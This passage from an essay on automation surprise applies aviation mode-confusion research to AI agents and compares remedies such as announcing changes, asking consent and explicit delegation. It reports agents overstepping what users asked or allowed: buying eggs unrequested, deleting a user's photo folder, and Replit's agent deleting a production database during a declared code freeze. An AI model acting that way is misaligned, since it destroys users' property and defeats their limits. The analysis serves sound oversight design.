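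The definition refers to what the user understood, but Wang and colleagues classified incidents by what the news reports recorded and avoided inferring anyone's mental state. This makes no difference in the case of the eggs, because the request and the purchase were both clear. In less clear cases, a user may complain about an action she would have welcomed if it had turned out well, which gives researchers of software agents the same problem with hindsight that accident investigators have.

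Wang and colleagues don't classify these cases as mode errors. They connect mode error and automation surprise with two other categories, one in which users can't see what the agent is doing and one in which nobody notices a failure before it affects something else. They also don't use the two consistency requirements, so the last column below is an interpretation of their incidents, not their finding.

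| Incident | Category in the study | What the user wanted | What the agent did | Requirement that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap eggs | Boundary violation | To find out where eggs were cheap | Bought a dozen | First |
| ChatGPT with its memory switched off | Accumulated behavioral drift | To keep earlier conversations out of new ones | Addressed users by names inferred from earlier conversations | First |
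| A login guard by the coding agent Lovable | Failure goes undetected | To admit users and keep others out | Wrote a guard that did the reverse | Second |
| Claude Cowork tidying a desktop | Limited visibility | A tidy desktop, with the family photographs still there | Removed a folder with about 15 years of photographs | Depends on what the user delegated |

The ChatGPT case is closest to mode confusion in a cockpit, because users had chosen a setting that should have ended a task, and the task went on. The login guard fits less well. The agent took on the task of writing it but got the logic backwards, which is more like a malfunction, and the goals-and-tasks account was meant to exclude malfunctions. In aviation, an analyst can check the specification to see what the automation was designed to do, but an agent that writes a new program for each request may have no comparable specification.

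The example of the photographs shows a gap in the requirements. Removing the folder did make the desktop tidier, so the agent's task served one of the user's goals. The user also wanted to keep the photographs, but had perhaps never thought of relying on the agent for that. Read strictly, both requirements are then met even though the agent destroys something the user wanted to keep. One solution is to assume that anyone who hands over a job also relies on the agent to leave other valuable things alone. The second requirement then fails, because the agent was doing nothing to protect the photographs. Another solution is to add a third requirement, that no task may work against a goal the operator still has. Cockpit cases seldom require a choice between the two, since an autopilot has a short, fixed list of tasks, while an agent with access to someone's files can affect goals that she never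 mentioned.

Wang and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research on automation, which dealt mostly with trained operators and machines with fixed functions. They add that a pilot can look at a display again, while an agent may already have acted on the user's files. This contrast is less convincing, since a crew whose aircraft has lost its speed near the ground doesn't get another chance either.

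Like the aviation accidents, the 695 incidents can't be used to estimate a rate, because they were collected for the harm or controversy they caused. The pilot surveys have almost the opposite bias, because they consist mainly of surprises that the pilots noticed in time. If users of coding agents were asked how often in the past year they had wondered what the agent was doing, they could well say far more than three times, with most of those events as harmless as the pilots' surprises.

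A user can also be wrong about whether an agent has a mode at all. In July 2025, a company founder told Replit's coding agent to make no changes during a code freeze, and the agent deleted his production database. The freeze was an instruction in the same conversation as all the others, although the word suggests a mode in which the software would refuse any command that changes something. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can still break such a prohibition. The founder relied on the freeze to protect his data, but no part of the system had the task of enforcing it.

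## Whether automation should tell the operator, ask first, or not change by itself

To address mismatches like the one at Replit, designers can have the automation announce its changes, have it ask before making them, let the operator explicitly assign tasks and set limits on them, or eliminate automatic changes. An announcement usually comes after the change, so it can only shorten a mismatch between goals and tasks, whereas the other three options could prevent one.

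Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* names two main causes of surprise, inadequate mental models and inadequate information about the state of the automation. Announcing a change supplies the information but does little for a pilot who doesn't understand what the change means. Trippe and Mauro concluded from their pilot reports that no single general intervention can prevent automation surprise, though combining better training, displays and coordination with air traffic control might work.

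### Cues on the wrist and at the edge of vision

Cockpits announce most mode changes in small text that pilots have to look at directly. Sarter (2001) argued in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams* that such displays make pilots take in information piece by piece and are poor at drawing their attention to unexpected events. Sarter and her students tried using touch and peripheral vision instead. In both trials, flight instructors flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to detect uncommanded mode changes and other events, such as traffic. The instructors' other work ranged from almost nothing, with the autopilot flying, to managing the automation.

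Sklar and Sarter published the touch trial in 1999. According to Ohio State University's *Vibrations May Deliver Crucial Information To Pilots* (2000), it had 21 pilots who averaged more than 600 flying hours. A third had only the visual display, a third wore a vibrating device on the wrist, and a third had both. The pilots with only the display noticed 83 percent of the changes, while the other two groups noticed nearly all. The vibration cut the response time from about five seconds to two for one event, and by about a second for most others.

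*Peripheral visual feedback* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2001) compared the ordinary mode display with two alternatives. Sarter describes these as a more conspicuous version of that display and a strip along the bottom of both monitors. With either alternative, pilots detected more mode changes and responded faster, without disruption to their other tasks. Under heavy workload, pilots with the peripheral cues still missed many changes, while detection by touch stayed nearly perfect. A follow-up study found that peripheral cues are much less effective against a moving background of similar colours, which is typical of modern cockpits.

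Pilots could also usually tell two kinds of mode change apart by the colour of the light or by which side of the wrist vibrated. They misidentified one of 576 changes with the lights and seven of 168 with the vibrations. The 576 include changes that pilots missed altogether, so the error rate for the lights is somewhat understated.

These trials are good evidence that a cue can reach a busy pilot, but weaker evidence that pilots would keep responding to it. The participants knew that detecting mode changes was part of their job, and they took part only briefly. In service, pilots want and expect most mode changes, and a pilot whose wrist vibrates for all of them may learn to ignore it. Pilots in the trials also sometimes missed the vibration when that arm was busy, for example with the controls. The MD-88 captain was apparently reaching for the vertical speed wheel when his autopilot began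 to level off, so he might have missed a vibration too.

In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 papers published since 2011 and found only one long-term study of ordinary use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. Most of the other studies took place in simulators or laboratories. In cars and aircraft, designers mostly show the mode in words, without a common vocabulary, and many add icons, flashing lights or sounds. The reviewers concluded that these displays are often simple and sometimes outdated, but hard to extend without overloading the user. They thought prediction was a promising way to reduce the need for separate mode indicators.

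Designers could also save the most noticeable cues for actual conflicts, but a program would have to recognize those conflicts during the flight. Dehais, Peysakhovich and colleagues (2015) discussed real-time solutions in *"Automation Surprise" in Aviation*. Pizziol and colleagues' Petri nets could be used to find the blocked steps, but not to determine which of them the pilot is counting on.

### What certification rules require

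Regulators already require some announcements. The US rule on flight guidance systems in airliners, 14 CFR 25.1329, took its present form in 2006, and the European specification, CS 25.1329, is worded almost identically. The aircraft must show both pilots the current mode, any armed modes, and any transitions and reversions. The position of a switch does not count as an indication. Each pilot must get a visual and audible warning, distinct from all others, when the autopilot disengages. Autothrust disengagement requires only a caution to each pilot, which is a less urgent alert.

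By this standard, the simulated autopilot in Pizziol and colleagues' test was deficient, because its overspeed alarm silenced its disconnection alarm. But the rules are much stricter about losing a whole system than about losing one of its tasks. If the automation stays engaged but stops doing something the pilot relies on, changing a label on the display can be enough to satisfy them. The display on Asiana 214 showed HOLD much as it would have shown a change the crew wanted. The Boeing 777 is older than the 2006 rule, but the rule would not obviously have required a stronger alert.

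Accident investigators have recommended alerts that monitor whether the crew's goal is being met, which work even if the mode label is ambiguous or the pilot misunderstands it. After the Asiana crash, the NTSB called for design requirements for a low-energy alert, which would warn a crew when the aircraft has too little speed and height for its situation. After Turkish 1951, the Dutch Safety Board wanted Boeing and the regulators to assess an audible low-speed warning. Such alerts suit goals that rarely change, such as staying fast enough to fly. They wouldn't have helped the crew leaving Cairns, who wanted to follow a particular track over the ground when the automation had computed a different one.

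### A duty to tell one's partner

Certification rules list the events that call for an alert. Computer scientists who study teamwork have tried to derive obligations to inform from what it means to do something together. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses the example of a convoy in which driver A leads driver B until B knows the way home. Suppose each merely intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realizes that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up the goal, and the arrangement allows him to speed off. If B recognizes his way home, he can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A.

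Even polite drivers can misread each other. If A makes an odd turn, B may wrongly conclude that A can no longer lead him. If B stops with engine trouble, A may assume that B now knows the way. Each driver may also worry that the other will misread him.

Levesque and colleagues therefore defined a joint commitment that one partner can't dissolve privately. Both partners believe that the goal *p* is still unachieved and know that they both want it. They may stop only when they mutually believe that *p* has come true, that it never will, or that their reason for wanting it has gone. Mutual belief means that both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on. Until then, each partner *x* must have at least a "weak goal" towards the other partner *y*. With BEL for "believes", MB for "mutually believe", ◇ for "at some time" and □ for "from now on", the weak goal takes one of three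 forms:

- *x* does not believe *p* and wants it to come true: ¬BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇*p*)
- *x* believes *p* and wants both partners to know it: BEL(*x*, *p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(*x*, *y*, *p*))
- *x* believes *p* will never be true and wants both partners to know it: BEL(*x*, □¬*p*) ∧ GOAL(*x*, ◇MB(*x*, *y*, □¬*p*))

So a partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible stops working on it but takes on a new commitment to make this known. B, for example, has to signal before he pulls over. A later version of the weak goal, in Peter Stone's lecture slides, also covers a goal that has become irrelevant. Communication takes effort, but in *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) it lets the partners share the load in a way that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings, which is also what a pilot wants when delegating a task.

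A designer can treat this duty as a specification, whether or not an autopilot has beliefs or intentions. Whenever the automation stops a task that serves a delegated goal, it must keep signalling until the operator knows the task has stopped. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* observes that general-purpose models of teamwork among software agents typically include such a duty for an agent that can no longer perform its role. The table applies the specification to cases from cockpits, a ship and a car.

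| Case | Why the task no longer served the goal | Who would have to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Glideslope signal lost on approach | Following it became impossible | The autopilot |
| MD-88 level-off | The captain's input cancelled it | The autopilot |
| Turkish 1951 | The autothrottle treated the aircraft as about to land, so holding the speed seemed pointless | The autothrottle |
| Royal Majesty | The receiver lost its antenna and began to estimate positions | The receiver, because the autopilot had nothing to report |
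| Degani's cruise control | The driver no longer wanted to go 40 | The driver |
| Pilot enters a target without activating a mode | The automation never had the task | Nobody, because there was no joint commitment |

The need to notify the operator is least obvious in the MD-88 case, because the captain turned the wheel himself. But he had only asked for a different rate of climb. If the autopilot's logic treated this as a sign that he no longer wanted to level off at 5,000 feet, the autopilot had to report that inference. If it didn't, the autopilot still had to tell him that it could no longer level off there without a further input.

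The duty lasts until both partners know of the change, so a correct display alone does not fulfill it. The MD-88 only blanked a window, and the highlight on Asiana's mode display went out after ten seconds whether or not anyone had seen it. Requiring the pilot to acknowledge the message would be closer to the theory, although she might press the button without reading it.

Two simplifying assumptions make joint intention theory hard to apply in a cockpit. Levesque and colleagues assumed that partners can always reach mutual belief, but a pilot may be too busy to respond. They also assumed that an agent who thinks a goal is impossible never changes his mind, but a goal that seems impossible when a radio signal is lost may become possible when the signal returns. The theory also doesn't weigh the value of a message against the interruption it causes. According to *Implementing Hierarchical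 Agent-Human Teamworks*, the agents in STEAM, a working model based on the theory, deliberate about whether they need to communicate.

### When a notice is worth the interruption

*Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models* (Bolander and Grosinger, 2026) gives a stricter test for when a machine should speak. In its example, a robot called Rob knows that a sugar dispenser contains salt, but Hanna thinks it contains sugar. She also thinks the blue car behind her house is red. Rob should correct her about the dispenser if she is about to have coffee, but otherwise he would only be a nuisance. He may never have a reason to mention the car.

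The test depends on what Hanna expects, which can differ from what she will believe later. She expects the coffee to be sweet, but will know it is salty once she tastes it. Bolander and Grosinger write *E*ᵢφ for "agent *i* expects φ". *E*ᵢφ is true of a future state if φ holds in all the outcomes that *i* finds most plausible in advance. The agent falsely expects φ if φ will be false although the agent expects it (¬φ ∧ *E*ᵢφ).

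Let *U* be an outcome she wants to avoid, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ the actions about to happen, and ⇑(*i*, φ) the act of telling her φ. Telling her φ in the present state *s* is relevant if:

*s* ⊨ ¬*U* ∧ [*a*₁; …; *a*ₙ](*U* ∧ *E*ᵢ¬*U*) ∧ [⇑(*i*, φ); *a*₁; …; *a*ₙ](*U* → *E*ᵢ*U*)

The formula has three parts: things are fine now, the coming actions will lead to the bad outcome, and the operator expects that they won't. If the machine tells her φ first, she will foresee the bad outcome and can change her plans.

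The MD-88 case fits this well. Here *U* is climbing above 5,000 feet. Just after the captain turned the wheel, the aircraft was still below that altitude and was going to climb past it, but he expected it to level off. A message that no level-off was armed would have corrected him. It would have been relevant for most of the fifteen seconds or so before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet, and too late after that.

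An accurate message that vertical speed mode was active could still have failed the test, because it would not have told the captain that the altitude capture was no longer armed. By the same test, the automation should not send a message if a captain has forgotten which climb mode he selected but the capture is still armed, because his mistake won't make the aircraft climb past his target altitude.

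Deciding when to speak is harder. If Rob tells Hanna about the salt after she has poured it, he can still spare her the taste, but she will have to make a new cup. If he speaks too early, he may be wrong about what she is going to do. Bolander and Grosinger think he should wait if she is on the phone, unless the message is urgent, for example that she needs her insulin. They suggest computing the latest moment when a message still helps, but show that waiting until then isn't always best. For a pilot, that moment has to leave time to understand the message and act on it.

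Once a computer has a model of the situation, it can find a relevant message fairly easily, at least for simple physical outcomes like these. Getting the model is difficult because someone has to tell the machine which outcomes to avoid, and the machine has to represent what the operator expects, though nobody can read her mental model. An autopilot could roughly approximate this by assuming that a pilot who has selected 5,000 feet, and has not changed the selection, expects to stop there. The logic also assumes that she hears and believes the message. It doesn't require her to know the remedy, and most of Pizziol and colleagues' pilots who knew that their descent had stopped didn't know how to resume it.

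### Asking first

Aviation researchers distinguish two ways of giving the operator a say. In management by consent, the automation proposes a change and makes it only if she approves. In management by exception, it makes the change unless she objects. If she doesn't respond, the automation continues the old task under management by consent but begins the new one under management by exception.

Requiring consent keeps the automation from violating either consistency requirement on its own initiative, because it can't start an unwanted task or drop a wanted one unless the operator agrees. But consent doesn't work when the old task can't continue. An autopilot that is about to fly outside its speed range can't wait for the pilot to finish a radio call. Management by exception avoids that delay because the automation goes ahead unless the pilot objects, but a pilot who misses the proposal is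 no better off than one who misses an announcement.

Pilots also approve actions they shouldn't. In Olson and Sarter's (2001) *Management-by-Consent in Human–Machine Systems*, Boeing 757 pilots flew simulated descents in which either a clearance contained incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to detect these conflicts, especially under time pressure. Among problems with how the automation would carry out a clearance, they were most likely to miss those in which it would do more than they expected. This is a serious weakness because requiring consent should prevent such unexpected actions.

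Frequent requests for consent would probably make matters worse. Suppose an autopilot asked the pilot to approve ten mode changes on every flight. At the rate of surprises that de Boer and Hurts estimated, about one request in 1,100 would concern a change that would have surprised her. She would have no reason to refuse the other 1,099, and she might stop reading the requests before that one appeared. The ten is invented, and not all of her surprises come from mode changes, but a more realistic count would hardly change the conclusion.

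The timing of a request also matters. Sarter describes McFarlane's comparison of several ways to interrupt people. When people could negotiate when to be interrupted, they were most accurate on continuous tasks but sometimes dealt with the interruption too late. When the interruption came immediately, they handled it promptly but made more errors in what they had been doing. Flying by hand is a continuous task, and a lost level-off can't wait, so neither method suits every request in a cockpit.

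Designers can reduce the number of requests by having the automation ask only when a change would leave a delegated goal without a task, and they can word the question in terms of that goal. When the MD-88 captain turned the wheel, the automation would have asked whether to cancel the level-off at 5,000 feet. Asking "Change to vertical speed?" would not have helped, because he would have said yes and the level-off would still have been cancelled.

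### Delegating by name and with limits

On the MD-88, the captain had to build his climb out of separate settings, and one of them undid another. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed that the operator and the automation share a model of the tasks they might do. The model breaks each task into smaller ones, much as a play in a sports team's playbook consists of moves that every player knows. The operator decides each time how much to delegate. She can request a whole task by name and leave the details to the automation, or specify individual steps and limit how the automation carries them out.

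With such an interface, the captain could have delegated "climb to 5,000 feet and stop" as one task. The rate of climb would be a detail within that task, so he could double it without changing the altitude limit. A pilot couldn't enter a target and forget to give the automation the task of reaching it, because the target would be part of the task. This addresses the case in the last row of the joint intention table, where nobody had a duty to speak.

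The idea has done reasonably well in trials, though those trials did not test mode confusion. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision of Multiple Robots*. Participants directed a team of simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They did best when they could use both automated plays and manual control, though this slightly increased their workload. In a further experiment, flexible interfaces improved performance with four robots but not with eight, possibly because operators supervising that many did not have time to use the flexibility.

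Explicit delegation has two other weaknesses. First, the operator can only set limits she thinks of, so the user who wanted a tidy desktop would have had to think of telling the agent to leave the photographs alone. Second, a limit protects her only if some part of the system enforces it. An autopilot enforces its altitude limit unless something cancels it, but nothing enforced the code freeze at Replit.

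The shared model also doesn't help when the operator changes her mind and doesn't say so. Degani had given his cruise control an explicit task and target, and he still forgot about it.

### Removing changes, or sharing control

The simplest protection against an unnoticed mode change is to eliminate the change. This works best for side effects that don't serve the operator's goals, such as the one on the MD-88. With Leveson and Palmer's repair, pilots wouldn't have had to notice, remember or approve anything, but Rushby found that the repair itself needed fixes.

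Other indirect changes have to stay. If an autopilot couldn't begin a level-off by itself, the pilot would have to start it at the right second. If she was late, the aircraft would stay in the mode she had selected and climb past her target of 5,000 feet, so control over every task change wouldn't ensure that she met her goal. Protections against excessive speed are also hard to give up.

At Nagoya, the automation did harm by staying in go-around mode when the first officer pushed against it. Before the accident, Airbus had offered airlines a modification that would have disconnected the autopilot in that mode if a pilot pushed hard enough, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The modification adds an indirect mode change, in which the push cancels the automation's task, as touching the brake cancels cruise control. US and European rules now prohibit the autopilot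 from creating a potential hazard when a pilot overrides it by force.

Whether a change fits what the operator is trying to do matters more than whether it is indirect. Pushing against the autopilot is fairly good evidence that a pilot no longer wants what it is doing, but turning the vertical speed wheel is poor evidence that she no longer wants to stop at her selected altitude.

Under Trautman's shared control, the operator and the machine both contribute to every command, so there would be no handovers for either to miss. This might reduce mode confusion, but that is still a conjecture. The consistency requirements would also become harder to check. In a car that supplies part of the steering, a driver who relaxes her grip may be relying on the car to steer through the whole curve, and nothing switches off to show her that it won't.

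### A trial that could decide between the remedies

The remedies make different predictions, because a mismatch can begin in different ways.

| How the mismatch begins | Telling | Asking | Explicit delegation | Removing side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's input cancels another task | Helps if she takes in the message | Helps if she reads the request | Prevents it if the limit is part of the task | Prevents it |
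| A speed limit or lost signal stops a task | Helps | Little use, since the task can't continue | Helps only if she has specified a fallback | No effect |
| The operator changes her goal but not the task | Helps only if the machine can detect the change | No effect | Helps only if she updates the task | No effect |
| The operator relies on a task she never delegated | Helps if the machine flags a target that nothing is following | No effect | Prevents it | No effect |

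Researchers could test these predictions by randomly assigning airline crews to one of five versions of the same simulated autopilot. One version would have an ordinary display, and each of the others would add one remedy. The notices should name the lost task, and the requests should name the goal at stake, so that the trial compares good versions of both. All crews would need the same training time and enough ordinary flights to form habits. Each crew would then face all four kinds of mismatch, in varying order and among many harmless mode changes.

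The researchers should mainly measure how long the automation has no task serving a goal the crew rely on it for, unless the crew have knowingly taken over that goal. They should separately record whether the crew noticed the problem and whether the crew corrected it in time. They would also have to count errors in other work, unnecessary interventions, and approvals of changes that defeat the crew's goal. If the crews who were asked first still approved such changes after weeks of practice, asking would add interruptions without much protection. If removing side effects helped with the first kind of mismatch and caused no new mismatches, designers would have little reason to announce those changes instead of removing them.

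A trial on ordinary flights would have to be much larger. Suppose a remedy halves the rate of surprises from one every 110 flights to one every 220. If surprises occur independently, detecting the difference with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level takes about 5,200 flights in each group, or about 15 pilots each flying 28 flights a month for a year. De Boer and Hurts found that fewer than a tenth of surprises led to an undesired aircraft state, so showing that a remedy halves the rate of these states would take at least ten times as many flights, or more than 150 pilots in each group for a year. The trial would have to be larger still if some pilots are much more prone to surprises than others.
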